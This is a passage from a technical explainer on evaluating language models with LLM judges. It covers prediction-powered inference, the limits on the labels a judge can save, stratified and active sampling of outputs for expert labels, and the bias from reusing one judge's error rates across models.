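Dorner and colleagues showed that if a judge passes every bad output and its accuracy is above one half, ρ² is at most 1/9, so τ is at most 1.125. τ gets close to that limit only when the judge's accuracy is near 50% and the model's is near 75%. If the judge is right 80% of the time and the model 90%, ρ² is 0.012 and the judge saves about 1% of the labels. The correlation is negative because the judge passes all the bad outputs but fails some good ones, so the best tuning weight is negative too.

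Having more answer options helps, because two models that are both wrong may choose different answers, and then the judge correctly fails the output. How much it helps depends on how often their wrong answers coincide. For the same judge and model, with accuracies of 80% and 90%:

| Chance that both choose the same wrong answer | Ceiling on τ |
|---|---|
| 100% (only two options) | 1.01 |
| 60% | 1.07 |
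| 33% (random guesses among three wrong options) | 1.25 |
| 0% | 1.80 |

Kim and colleagues measured a rate of about 60% on HELM, which would put the savings near 6%. This assumes the model is right wherever the judge is, which is only roughly true of real models.

### Measured savings

Dorner and colleagues tested the limit with models from 2024 and earlier. On MMLU, they took the models' answers from HELM, combined all 57 subjects into one test, and used each judge's answers as the answer key. For every pair of judge and model, they computed the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the ground-truth labels and converted it to the ceiling 1/(1 − ρ²). This ceiling assumes unlimited verdicts and perfect tuning, so an actual evaluation would save fewer labels.

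| Test | Judges | Evaluated models | Ceiling on τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, verdicts | GPT-4, Claude Sonnet, Llama-3 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4, Llama-3.1 405B, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama-3 70B, Llama-2 7B | Below 2, except when leading models judged Llama-2 7B |
| MMLU, probabilities | Llama-3.1 405B | The same six | Below 2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro; slightly above 2 for Llama-3 70B; higher for Llama-2 7B |
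| MT-Bench | GPT-4 | GPT-4, Claude-v1, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B, LLaMA-13B | Below 2, but close to it for some models |
| TruthfulQA | The top three models on its HELM leaderboard | Those three and some weaker ones | Below 2 |

The exception on MMLU, Llama-2 7B, is consistent with the theorem because it was so much weaker than the leading models that the judges' agreement far exceeded its true score. The other results go beyond what the theorem guarantees. For example, GPT-4 was stronger than Llama-3 70B but still could not double the value of a label when judging it. On MMLU, many of the ceilings were well below two.

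For the test with probabilities, Dorner and colleagues ran Llama-3.1 405B themselves, because HELM does not record how confident a model was. They took the probabilities it assigned to the options A, B, C and D, rescaled them to add up to one, and used the probability of the evaluated model's answer as the score. These scores saved more ground-truth labels than pass-or-fail verdicts did for every evaluated model. Llama-3 70B, the model for which the savings just exceeded a factor of two, was 5% less accurate than the judge.

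For MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues used pairwise comparisons of replies to the first question of each conversation. They took the majority vote where several experts had judged the same pair, and dropped every comparison that the experts or GPT-4 declared a tie. Ties are often the hard cases, so the ceilings may be somewhat too high for an evaluation that includes them.

The theorem does not explain most of the MT-Bench results. Each comparison has one winner and one loser, so win rates average about 50%, and GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time. For a model that wins half the time, a judge with 85% sensitivity and specificity has a ρ² of 0.49, which gives a ceiling of 1.96, close to the best results. A somewhat better judge would have exceeded a factor of two on the models with win rates near 50%.

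TruthfulQA asks questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. When Dorner and colleagues used its leaderboard in November 2024, it did not include GPT-4, and the strongest model in their test was Palmyra-X, from the company Writer. Even using Palmyra-X to judge Llama-2 7B, the weakest model, reduced the number of ground-truth labels needed by a factor of less than two.

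A judge that is weaker overall might still be stronger in some subjects. Dorner and colleagues checked this by computing a separate ceiling for each of the 57 subjects in MMLU. When GPT-4 judged the stronger Claude and Llama-3.1 405B, the ceilings varied a lot and most were higher than the figure for the whole test, but none reached two. When the stronger models judged GPT-4, the ceiling exceeded two in 6 subjects with Claude as the judge and in only one with Llama-3.1 405B.

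### Savings in other studies

In studies that used PPI to evaluate language models before the theorem, the gains in effective sample size rarely exceeded 50% and never reached 100% (a τ of 2), according to Dorner and colleagues. One of these studies, *AutoEval Done Right* (2024), adapted PPI++ to model evaluation and to judges that output a probability for each possible label.

*Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) uses the same kind of correction for win rates and reports ρ² as a judge's "human annotation saving ratio". The theorem caps this ratio at 50%. The paper proposes raising the correlation when an off-the-shelf judge correlates too weakly with human preferences, but the cap still applies unless the judge also becomes more accurate than the model it grades.

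*Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data* (2025) reports gains of up to slightly more than 50%. It estimated regression coefficients from texts that language models had annotated for features such as politeness or political stance, so its results are only indirectly comparable with results from scoring a model.

Small judges can save almost no labels. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) used Qwen2.5-7B to predict human ratings on two datasets and collected labels for about 10% of the evaluation items. Compared with averaging those labels alone, using the unmodified judge raised the effective sample size by 2% on one dataset and lowered it by 40% on the other, which consisted of coding tasks. The 95% intervals still covered the true value 95.0% and 94.6% of the time. A well-tuned weight would not cause a 40% loss in a large sample, so the estimator probably gave the judge too much weight.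 Adjusting the judge towards human ratings improved the results on both datasets, but training and calibrating it required labels beyond the 10%, and calibration alone used 40% of each test set.

A savings factor below two can still be useful. In Arawjo's simulations of three-group comparisons, adding a corrected judge to the labels raised the chance of detecting a real difference by about 9 percentage points on average and 14 at most.

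### Judging and answering

The theorem compares the judge's agreement with the ground truth to the model's true score. Treating this as a comparison of the judge's accuracy with the model's assumes that judging an output is about as hard as producing it. The two comparisons are identical when each question has two possible answers and the judge's own answers serve as the key, because agreement then equals the judge's accuracy. With more options, agreement is usually higher than accuracy, because a judge whose own answer is wrong can still correctly reject a different wrong answer.

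Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge 89%. Both are right on 87%, the model alone on 3%, the judge alone on 2%, and neither on the remaining 8%. If they never give the same wrong answer, the judge errs only by rejecting the 3% of answers that the model alone gets right. Agreement is then 97% and the ceiling on τ is 3.9, even though the judge is the weaker model. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions both get wrong, agreement falls to 92% and the ceiling to 1.4. An evaluator should therefore compare the measured agreement with b rather than compare the two models' leaderboard positions.

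Dorner and colleagues say a judge could save more than half of the labels needed to evaluate a frontier model on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding it, or where there is enough data to train a specialised grader.

### Random labels and an unknown judge

The theorem assumes that the evaluator chooses which outputs to label at random. In the strict judge example, 80% of the labels in a random sample go to outputs that passed, even though all of these are good. An evaluator who labels more of the outputs that failed can exceed the theorem's limit.

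It also assumes that the evaluator knows nothing about the judge's error rates beyond what the labels show. Without this assumption, the limit disappears. By Shen and colleagues' formula for exactly known error rates, the 200 labels and 10,000 verdicts of the running example would be worth about 4,100 labels, a savings factor of about 20. The same judge saves only 38% of the labels when its error rates are unknown. Nearly all of the limit therefore comes from having to use labels to learn how the judge errs on this particular model.

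Such knowledge is hard to get for a new model. Error rates measured on older models may not carry over, because a judge tends to miss different things in a stronger model's outputs. In the earlier example, an error of two points in the sensitivity cancelled the benefit.

### Hard benchmarks

If agreement is at least one half and at most b, then b must also be at least one half. The lower limit on agreement excludes judges that are wrong so often that reversing their verdicts would make them accurate. The requirement on b is more restrictive, because even good models get less than half of the answers right on some difficult tests.

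One version of the limit still holds for these. Swapping good with bad and pass with fail leaves the correlation unchanged, so if agreement is between one half and 1 − b, then τ is at most 2(1 − b). A judge that fails every output has an agreement of 1 − b, so this version applies to judges whose passes are wrong at least half of the time.

If neither condition holds, the evaluator can use the general formula from step 3:

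ceiling on τ = 2b(1 − b) / (1 − SO)

An evaluator can estimate everything in it from a pilot sample. The evaluator computes the share r of good outputs separately among the passes and the fails, calculates r² + (1 − r)² for each group, and averages the two results, weighting them by the judge's pass and fail rates.

Suppose a model and a judge each answer 20% of the questions on a hard test correctly. Both are right on 15% of the questions, only the model is right on 5%, only the judge is right on another 5%, and both are wrong on 75%. If they give the same wrong answer on a tenth of the questions they both get wrong, the judge passes 22.5% of the outputs, and two thirds of these are correct. It fails the other 77.5%, of which 6.5% are correct. The soft agreement is 0.806 and the ceiling is 0.32/0.194, or 1.65. If they never gave the same wrong answer, every output the judge passed would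 be correct and the ceiling would be 3.4. When a test has many possible wrong answers, two models that agree are probably both right, so a judge with 20% accuracy could save about 70% of the labels in this second case.

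## Choosing which outputs to label

The factor-of-two limit applies to labels on randomly drawn outputs. But an evaluator can run the judge before collecting any labels and use its verdicts to choose which outputs to send to an expert. In the running example, half of the outputs that the judge fails are good, while only 1.2% of those it passes are bad. A label on a failed output therefore provides much more information than a label on a passed one, yet about 164 outputs in a random sample of 200 are ones the judge passed.

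### Stratified sampling

In stratified sampling, the evaluator divides the outputs into groups, called strata, and fixes in advance how many labels each group gets.

1. Run the judge on all the outputs and group them by verdict, or by ranges of the judge's score.
2. Set a number of labels for each group, and draw that many of its outputs at random.
3. Find the share of good outputs among each group's labels.
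4. Average these shares, weighting each by the group's share of all outputs.

Suppose the evaluator labels 100 passes and finds 99 good, then labels 100 fails and finds 51 good. The plain average of the 200 labels is 75%, which is far too low because fails make up half of the labels but only 18% of the outputs. Weighting each group by its share of the outputs gives 0.82 × 0.99 + 0.18 × 0.51, or 90.4%.

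Let W be a group's share of all outputs, r the share of its outputs that are good, and m the number of labels it gets. When verdicts are plentiful, the variance of the estimate is

variance = sum over groups of W² × r(1 − r)/m

The simplest method, proportional allocation, gives each group the same share of the labels as it has of the outputs. Here that means labelling 164 passes and 36 fails. The variance is then the average of r(1 − r) over all outputs, divided by n. The proof of the factor-of-two limit showed that this average equals b(1 − b)(1 − ρ²). The label-savings factor is therefore 1/(1 − ρ²), or 1.64, which is also the ceiling for tuned PPI.

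If the sample is already stratified by a pass-or-fail verdict, applying PPI as well gains nothing. All the outputs in a group have the same verdict, so there is no difference between the labelled outputs and the rest for PPI to correct. Both methods deal with the chance that a random sample contains too many or too few of the outputs that the judge fails. Stratified sampling prevents this imbalance, while PPI adjusts for it afterwards. By a standard approximation, adjusting afterwards leaves about 2% more variance than stratified sampling when there are 200 labels, and 13% more when there are 30.

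Neyman allocation, named after the statistician who introduced double sampling, minimises the variance for a given number of labels. It gives each group labels in proportion to

W × √(r(1 − r))

which is the group's size times the standard deviation of its labels. For the passes this is 0.82 × 0.110 = 0.09, and for the fails it is 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.09. The best plan is therefore to spend half of the labels on the 18% of outputs that the judge fails.

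### Exceeding the factor of two on paper

Under Neyman allocation, the variance is the square of the sum of these products, divided by n. In the running example this is 0.18²/n = 0.0324/n, compared with 0.09/n without a judge, so τ is 2.78. The judge is still no more accurate than the model, and only the choice of outputs to label has changed. With 10,000 verdicts, a 95% interval of ±3 points would take about 140 labels, compared with 238 for tuned PPI on random labels and 384 without a judge.

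The difference is larger for a strict judge, which never passes a bad output and makes as many mistakes as the model. Its passes need no labels. Its fails make up a share 2(1 − b) of the outputs, and half of them are good, so putting every label on the fails gives a variance of

[2(1 − b)]² × ¼ / n = (1 − b)²/n

and dividing b(1 − b)/n by this gives τ = b/(1 − b). For a model that is right 90% of the time, the factor is 9. With random labels, the same judge reaches only 1.8.

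The table compares four judges of a model with a true score of 90%. The first three agree with the labels on 90% of outputs. The fourth is right on 80% of questions with two possible answers and marks all of the model's errors as correct.

| Judge | τ with random labels | τ with Neyman allocation | Share of labels spent on fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example (p = q = 0.9) | 1.64 | 2.78 | 50% |
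| Lenient (p = 0.95, q = 0.45) | 1.21 | 1.31 | 17% |
| Strict (p = 0.889, q = 1) | 1.80 | 9.00 | 100% |
| Passes every error (p = 0.889, q = 0) | 1.01 | 1.125 | 0% |

All of these factors come from the variance formula and assume that r is known for each group. In practice, an evaluator does not know r, and the largest gains depend on the part of r that is hardest to check.

For the strict judge, the factor of 9 would cut the 384 labels in the budgeting example to 43, all on failed outputs. But these labels don't show whether the passes are all good. If k randomly chosen passes contain no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate among all passes is about 3/k. To show that wrong passes change the score by no more than 3 points, the evaluator would need about 80 labelled passes with no errors, which is more than the 43 labels on failed outputs.

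The problem gets worse as models improve. If b, p and q are all 99%, Neyman allocation has a theoretical factor of 25 and still assigns half the labels to passes. But only one pass in 9,802 is bad, so 100 labels on passes have a 99% chance of finding no errors. They would probably look the same if the judge were missing ten times as many errors. Even in the running example, 100 labelled passes have a 29% chance of including no bad output. The usual formula then estimates the variance among passes as zero, which makes the interval too narrow.

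In the last row of the table, the judge shares the model's mistakes. Every output it fails is actually good, so the evaluator should label only passes, and even then the factor is just 1.125. An evaluator who assumed this judge was like the one in the running example, and used half of the labels on fails, would get a factor of 0.56. Ignoring the judge and labelling at random would be almost twice as efficient. Proportional allocation would still give 1.01, and in large samples it never does worse than random labelling, however bad the judge is.

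### Stratified PPI

When a judge gives graded scores, the scores still vary within each group, so a correction can still improve the estimate. In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) combined the two methods by applying PPI separately in each group and giving each group its own tuning weight. They proved that, when estimating an average with proportional allocation and large samples, this is at least as precise as PPI without groups. The two are equally precise only if every group has the same average label and the same average score.

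Stratification helps most when the judge's errors differ between groups. In one of the paper's simulations, the judge's bias differed between two groups. Ordinary PPI treated this difference as noise and was barely better than using the labels alone. Stratified PPI removed each group's bias separately. When the two groups were alike, stratification neither helped nor hurt.

The optimal allocation for this method follows Neyman's rule, but replaces the standard deviation of the label with that of the gap between the label and the weighted score. The evaluator cannot know this standard deviation before labelling, so Fisch and colleagues estimate it from the judge's confidence. If the judge gives an output an 80% chance of being good, they treat its label as a random draw with an 80% chance of being good. Wrong confidence scores lead to a poor allocation but do not bias the estimate, and the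 intervals remain valid in large samples.

The tests used ten groups defined by the judge's score. On Seahorse, a dataset of human ratings of whether a machine-written summary is faithful to its source, 300 ratings combined with the judge's scores gave about the same precision as 600 ratings alone. On AttributedQA, which tests whether a system's answers are correct and supported by the documents it cites, PPI narrowed the confidence interval by about 20% compared with labels alone, and the stratified version narrowed it by about 30%. Matching those intervals with labels alone would take roughly 1.6 and 2.0 times as many labels, respectively.

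These results do not contradict the limit for judges no more accurate than the model. The judges were models fine-tuned for the grading task or a closely related one, and the systems they graded were modest by later standards. For leading models, factors above two were rare when Dorner and colleagues treated each MMLU subject as a separate group. But their test deliberately left out any benefit from the grouping itself. It measured how much the judge adds when the outputs to label are chosen at random within each subject, not how much an evaluator could gain by labelling more of the outputs the judge marks as failures.

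### Active sampling

Instead of setting a number for each group, the evaluator can give every output its own probability of getting a label. This is active sampling. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, estimate an average from such labels by weighting each one by the inverse of its probability. If v is the judge's verdict or score, y the label and π the probability, each output contributes

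v + (y − v)/π if it gets a label, and v if it does not

and the estimate is the average of these contributions. An output with a 5% chance of a label counts 20 times when it gets one, so on average its gap counts exactly once, and the estimate is unbiased for any set of probabilities above zero. With equal probabilities, the method reduces to plain PPI.

With M outputs in total, the variance is

[Var(y) + average of (y − v)² × (1/π − 1)] / M

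The best probability of labeling an output is proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on that output. A judge that only passes or fails outputs gives just two levels of expected error, one for each verdict. If the evaluator replaces each verdict with the share of good outputs among those that received it, the rule reproduces Neyman's half-and-half split in the running example. To do better, the evaluator needs confidence scores that indicate which individual verdicts are doubtful.

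Overconfident scores can make the estimate very unstable. Suppose an evaluator with 10,000 outputs gives one of them a 0.1% chance of a label because the judge is almost certain that it is good. If the output is in fact bad, the evaluator will usually miss the error, but if it does get a label, it counts as 1,000 outputs and lowers the estimate by 10 points. Zrnic and Candès therefore mix their probabilities with a uniform rule. With half the weight on the uniform rule and a budget of 200 labels, every output has at least a 1% chance of a label, and no single error can move the estimate by more than about one point.

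Zrnic and Candès report needing over 80% fewer labels than methods that use no predictions, on data from opinion surveys, a census and protein research. Part of that reduction comes from the predictions and part from choosing what to label. None of these applications involved evaluating an AI model that might be better than the predictor.

The right mix of active and uniform sampling depends on how good the confidence scores are. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) estimates it from data. The method considers a path of sampling rules from purely active to purely uniform, all with the same expected number of labels. It predicts the judge's squared error on each output and uses these predictions to estimate the variance under each rule. Because the predictions may be wrong, it chooses the rule with the lowest worst-case variance over a set range of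 prediction errors. If the predictions become accurate as data accumulate, the method asymptotically does no worse than purely active or purely uniform sampling.

One of their examples estimates a presidential candidate's approval rating from a Pew survey, using a predictor whose confidence scores were unreliable because it was trained on a small dataset. Plain active sampling did worse than uniform sampling, and its precision varied much more between runs. The robust version did better than both. All three methods reached their target coverage of 90%, so the unreliable confidence scores reduced precision without affecting validity.

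### Pricing judge calls

The methods so far take the number of judge verdicts and labels as given. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, start from a total budget and work out how to divide it. Let D be the average squared gap between the judge's score and the label. If the evaluator chooses outputs at random, the best share of them to label is

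√[ (price of a judge call / price of a label) × D / (Var(y) − D) ]

provided that D is small enough for this to be below 1. Otherwise the judge is not worth using, and the whole budget should go on labels. Since the share depends on the square root of the price ratio, a label that becomes four times as expensive only halves it.

In the running example, D for the raw verdicts is the disagreement rate, 0.10. This exceeds the variance of the labels, 0.09, so the formula rules out using the judge. Plain PPI was worse than the labels alone for the same reason. If the evaluator replaces each verdict with the proportion of good outputs among those with that verdict, D falls to 0.055 and the best share of outputs to label becomes 1.25 times the square root of the price ratio.

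- If a label costs 100 times as much as a judge call, the evaluator should label one output in eight. The same precision then costs 29% less than with labels alone.
- If a label costs 10,000 times as much, the evaluator should label one output in 80, which saves 38%. Free judge calls would save 39%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also derived the best active rule for a given budget. The evaluator labels each output with a probability proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on it, and labels every output whose expected error is above a threshold. At the price ratio of 100, the rule labels about 6% of the passes and 27% of the fails in the running example, and saves 56% of the cost instead of 29%. If the judge is equally unreliable on all outputs, the active rule is the same as the random one.

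These rules are ideals because they require error rates that the evaluator does not know at the start. In experiments with estimated error rates, Angelopoulos and colleagues found the largest savings on tasks where some examples were much harder than others. They also encountered unreliable confidence scores and what they call "cold-start" problems, in which there are too few labels at first to estimate where the judge errs.

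### What each step adds to plain stratification

Most of these studies compare a new method with labels alone or with ordinary PPI, so they don't show whether it beats grouping outputs by score and averaging the labels. Liu, Zou and colleagues (October 2026) made that comparison in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*. Every item in their four datasets already had a human label, so they could reveal only the labels each method selected and then compare its estimate with the true average.

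| Dataset | Items | What the labels measure | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 648 | Which of two replies people prefer | Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3.8-27B |
| Chatbot Arena | 2,870 | Whether people prefer a GPT-4 model's reply | The same two |
| HelpSteer3 | 2,017 | Which of two replies people prefer | The same two |
| AttributedQA | 1,000 for each of 19 systems | Whether the cited evidence supports the answer | AutoAIS, an automatic scorer |

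In the main comparison, each method could use labels for a quarter of the items. The reference method divided the items into ten groups by judge score, or into ten groups within each existing category, such as coding or general questions. It then sampled from each group in proportion to its size and took a weighted average of the labels.

Grouping by score was itself a large improvement. Without it, the mean squared error was 7% to 62% higher on the preference datasets and 1.5 to 3 times as high on AttributedQA. These ratios are in effect the factors by which grouping reduces the number of labels needed. The savings could be larger on AttributedQA because even the best system there supported only 71% of its answers, which left room for a scorer more accurate than the systems. The benefit disappeared when Liu and colleagues shuffled the scores at random, so it came from the information in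 the scores.

Correcting the estimate with PPI afterwards added very little. Even with the best possible linear weights, calculated from all the hidden labels, the error fell by only a further 1.00% to 5.27%. Weights fitted to the available labels did slightly worse than no correction on the preference datasets, and reduced the error by at most about 3% on AttributedQA. Without score groups, the same kinds of correction reduced the error on the preference datasets by 4% to 38%. Corrections add little after grouping because the scores hardly vary within each group.

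### When confident scores are wrong

Uneven allocation had larger effects on error, both good and bad. Liu and colleagues estimated each group's variability from the judge's probabilities, much as Fisch and colleagues had done, and gave more labels to the more variable groups. This lowered the error for 13 of the 19 AttributedQA systems. Across all 19, the change in error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase.

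The largest reduction was for a system called RTR-2. None of the labels in its five lowest-scoring groups varied, so the evaluator could safely move labels elsewhere. The largest increase was for Post + rerank. Only 77% of the answers in its highest-scoring group were supported, but their scores were close to 1, which implied that almost all of them were, so the rule cut the group's labels from 25 to 5.

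The second-largest increase, 51%, was for RTR + rerank. Both systems use AutoAIS to choose among their candidate answers, which probably explains the result, because the candidates they select include the unsupported answers that AutoAIS wrongly rates most highly. The same could happen with any model whose developers trained it or filtered its outputs with the judge that later grades them. Targeted labelling then assigns fewer labels to the outputs where the judge is wrong.

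Liu and colleagues reduced the error in 20 of 27 cases by making the judge less confident, moving its probabilities towards an even split. Making the probabilities more extreme increased the error in 26 of the 27. Another safeguard was to allocate a fifth of the labels proportionally before applying the rule to the rest. The table shows how this and other methods compared with proportional stratified sampling on AttributedQA, at a budget of 250 labels per system.

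| Method | Systems with lower error, out of 19 | Change in mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation by the judge's probabilities | 13 | −50% to +72% |
| The same, after a proportional first fifth | 17 | −51% to +25% |
| Allocation learned from labels in a pilot | 14 | −48% to +97% |
| Active sampling, with a cap on labels | 7 | −27% to +65% |
| Robust active sampling | 4 | −17% to +35% |

As promised, the robust method beat uniform sampling for 18 of the 19 systems when both used the same pilot and the same kind of correction. But stratified sampling is a stronger baseline than uniform sampling, and the robust method never beat the stratified average on the preference datasets. The robust method also controls only the expected number of labels, and it exceeded the budget of 250 in about 48% of runs.

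Potential gains were smaller on the preference datasets. Even a perfect allocation of labels would have reduced the error by at most about 3% on AlpacaFarm and Chatbot Arena, and by 8% to 11% on HelpSteer3. One reason may be that people's preferences vary at every level of the judge's score, so every level needs labels. The judges were also fairly small models, and a better judge might separate the easy cases more clearly.

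### Intervals and rankings

An evaluator who cannot trust the judge's probabilities might use a pilot sample to decide how to allocate labels. In the comparison, the pilot used at least a fifth of the budget. For all 19 AttributedQA systems, an allocation based only on the pilot labels did worse than one based on the judge's scores, because each group had only a few pilot labels. Averaging the two allocations worked better, reducing the error for 17 of the 19 systems, typically by about 7%, but for only one of the eight combinations of preference target and judge.

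However, the usual 95% intervals for this averaged allocation contained the true score only 88.09% to 93.54% of the time, depending on the system. With a purely learned allocation, they contained it between 75% and 91% of the time. One cause is that the estimate is biased. A group whose pilot labels happen to vary little gets few further labels, so that unusual pilot has a large effect on the group's average, whereas a group whose pilot labels vary a lot gets many more, which reduce the pilot's effect.

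The second cause was unreliable standard errors. For one method with an unbiased estimate, the estimated variance was also right on average, but its median was only 55% to 75% of the true value. Most intervals were too narrow and a few were far too wide. Coverage was 85% to 93%, and rose to about 94% to 95% when Liu and colleagues substituted the true variance. Fixing the allocation in advance avoids the bias, but coverage can still be too low when groups are small. It was 85.5% with 100 labels on Post + rerank and a fixed allocation based on the judge's probabilities.

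Lower errors for individual systems also did not guarantee a better choice between them. The evaluation picked the truly best of the 19 systems with these frequencies:

| Labels per system | Proportional allocation | Allocation by the judge's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 89.9% | 85.8% |
| 250 | 99.1% | 97.2% |
| 350 | 99.8% | 99.3% |

At 250 labels, the uneven allocation had lowered the error for most systems. But RTR + rerank, the best system, was one of the two it harmed most, and noise in the top system's score affects the choice of winner more than precision in the scores of lower systems. The averaged allocation from the pilot did better, choosing the best system 99.4% of the time and putting 5.99% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 6.68% for proportional allocation. It was slightly worse at identifying the top three. An evaluator who needs a ranking should therefore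 test how well the sampling plan ranks systems instead of relying on the average error.

### The order in which to try these methods

An evaluator who has not yet collected any labels could proceed as follows.

1. **Group the outputs by judge score and sample proportionally.** This is the starting point that Liu and colleagues recommend, with five to ten groups and fewer if labels are scarce. On HelpSteer3, which has four categories of question, ten score groups per category made 40 groups in all. With 100 labels, 30 of them got only two labels each, and five groups per category gave a lower error. For a judge that gives only a pass or a fail, two groups are enough.
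2. **Move some of the labels towards the doubtful groups, but not all of them.** In the running example, a split halfway between proportional and Neyman allocation puts 132 labels on passes and 68 on fails. It gives a factor of 2.5, most of the way to 2.78. If the judge turned out to pass every error, the same halfway rule would give a factor of 0.79 instead of 0.56. Existing labels for a similar model are the best guide to whether the judge's fails really are the doubtful cases, and an evaluator without any has good reason to stay with proportional allocation.
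3. **Add a correction only where the grouping leaves something to correct.** That is the case if the groups are broad, or if someone has already drawn the labels at random. With random labels and pass-or-fail verdicts, tuned PPI recovers almost everything that proportional sampling would have gained.
4. **Use a pilot or individual probabilities last.** They suit tasks where difficulty varies widely and the judge's confidence tracks its errors. The evaluator should first replay the whole procedure on an older dataset with complete labels, count the pilot towards the budget, and check how often the intervals contain the true score.

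## Reusing labels across several models

An evaluator scoring several models can avoid paying for new labels for each one if the questions have fixed answers. An expert works out each answer once, and the resulting answer key provides a ground-truth label for every model's answer, including those of models released later. For open-ended outputs such as essays or medical advice, each grade applies to a single output, so the expert has to grade every new model's outputs separately.

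Written grading criteria can be reused across models, but each model's responses still need a new verdict on every criterion. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) uses HealthBench, a medical benchmark with 5,000 test cases and 48,562 criteria. Grading ten models on it would take almost half a million verdicts.

Suppose ten models all resemble the one in the running example, and each score has to be as precise as 200 labels alone would make it. With 10,000 judge-only outputs per model, the costs are:

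| Task and method | Labels for all ten models |
|---|---|
| Fixed answers, answer key without a judge | 200 |
| Open-ended, labels alone | 2,000 |
| Open-ended, tuned PPI with labels for each model | 1,230 |
| Open-ended, one set of judge error rates for all models | about 330 |

If writing the answer key is expensive, tuned PPI reduces the number of questions it must cover from 200 to 123. Each model still gets its own correction, because the key is used to label all ten models' answers. Labels on open-ended outputs can also be reused when the judge changes. Fiedler notes that the evaluator only has to run the new judge on the already labeled outputs.

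### One set of error rates for every model

The last row of the table describes a tempting shortcut based on the Rogan–Gladen formula, which needs only the judge's sensitivity, its specificity, and its pass rate on the model being scored. An evaluator could measure sensitivity and specificity once, on an older model with labels, and then score every new model from the judge's verdicts alone.

Labels from one model can be reused for another only if the judge is equally likely to pass a good output, and equally likely to fail a bad one, whichever model wrote it. Lee and colleagues consider this plausible in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* because evaluators normally use the same judge and prompt throughout, but the judge's error rates can also depend on the outputs themselves.

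### How different error rates bias the score

Let p′ and q′ be the judge's sensitivity and specificity measured on the older model, and let J′ = p′ + q′ − 1. Let b be the new model's true score, and let p and q be the judge's actual sensitivity and specificity on the new model.

1. If the judge had the old error rates on the new model too, its pass rate would be bp′ + (1 − b)(1 − q′), and the formula would correctly give b.
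2. The actual pass rate is bp + (1 − b)(1 − q), which differs from this by b(p − p′) − (1 − b)(q − q′).
3. The formula attributes the difference to the model's quality. It counts each point of pass rate as 1/J′ points of true score.

The result is Fiedler's bias formula:

bias = [b(p − p′) − (1 − b)(q − q′)] / J′

Suppose the older model is the one in the running example, and a newer model is slightly worse. The newer model's mistakes are more convincing, so the judge catches only half of them.

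| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| True score | 90% | 88% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | 90% | 50% |
| Raw judge score | 82.0% | 85.2% |
| Score with the older model's error rates | 90.0% | 94.0% |

The newer model is 2 points worse but appears 4 points better. With 200 labels on the older model and 10,000 verdicts on each, the 95% interval for this gap runs from about 2.5 to 5.5 points in the newer model's favour. Tuned PPI with 200 labels for each model would give an interval extending about 5 points on either side of the correct value, −2. That interval would be too wide to show which model is better, but it would not lead to a confident choice of the wrong one.

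A weaker judge makes the bias larger. If sensitivity and specificity were both 70% on the older model, and specificity fell to 30% on the newer one, the same 40-point drop would add 12 points to the newer model's score instead of 6. For accurate models, a difference in sensitivity causes more bias than an equal difference in specificity, because most outputs are good. A 5-point difference in sensitivity would shift the newer model's score in the table by 5.5 points.

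The shared correction also cannot fix a wrong ranking. When the evaluator subtracts one corrected score from another, q′ cancels, and the estimated gap is the raw gap divided by J′. As long as J′ is positive, the correction makes the estimated gaps larger but keeps the models in the same order as the raw verdicts.

### Why PPI offers no way around this

PPI normally requires labels for the model it evaluates. Suppose an evaluator tries to use it with a shared sample instead, taking the average label ȳ and average verdict v̄ from the older model and the average verdict V̄ from the new one:

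estimate = ȳ + λ(V̄ − v̄)

Normally V̄ and v̄ differ only by chance, but here they also differ because one model is better than the other. If the judge's error rates are the same for both models, a true gap of one point changes the judge's pass rate by J points, so λ must be 1/J to recover the full gap.

With that weight, PPI and Rogan–Gladen are the same estimator. In the labelled sample, the average verdict satisfies v̄ = ȳp′ + (1 − ȳ)(1 − q′), so ȳ = (v̄ + q′ − 1)/J′. Substituting this into the PPI estimate gives (V̄ + q′ − 1)/J′, which is the Rogan–Gladen formula.

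In the running example, the weight with shared labels is 1/J = 1.25, compared with a best weight of 0.48 when the model has its own labels. As the judge becomes less informative, the weight with shared labels grows without limit, while the weight with the model's own labels falls to zero and the estimate relies on those labels. Fiedler shows that any method must divide by J if it infers the gap between two models from their pass rates and a shared set of error rates.

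### Fiedler's simulations

To see how much this matters, Fiedler simulated comparisons between two models with a true gap of 5 points. On each model, the judge's sensitivity equaled its specificity. In one series, Fiedler kept J 0.05 higher on the better model and varied the judge's overall quality. In the other, Fiedler kept J at 0.3 on the worse model and increased it on the better one.

Even a 0.05 difference in J between the two models made the shared correction unreliable. Its 95% intervals contained the true gap too rarely at moderate values of J, and even less often as J fell. In the other series, the raw verdicts were biased even when both models had the same J, because a J of 0.3 shrinks a 5-point gap to 1.5 points. But once the difference in J reached 0.3, the shared correction was more biased and had lower coverage than the raw verdicts.

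The bias formula shows how large the error can be. Suppose a judge has a J of 0.3 on the labelled model and 0.6 on a new model, with sensitivity equal to specificity on each. If the new model's true score is 70%, the shared correction estimates it at 90%.

Measuring error rates separately for each model removed most of this bias, but the Rogan–Gladen estimates were still very noisy. PPI++ with labels for each model had close to 95% coverage throughout.

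### Biology: a confident answer in the wrong direction

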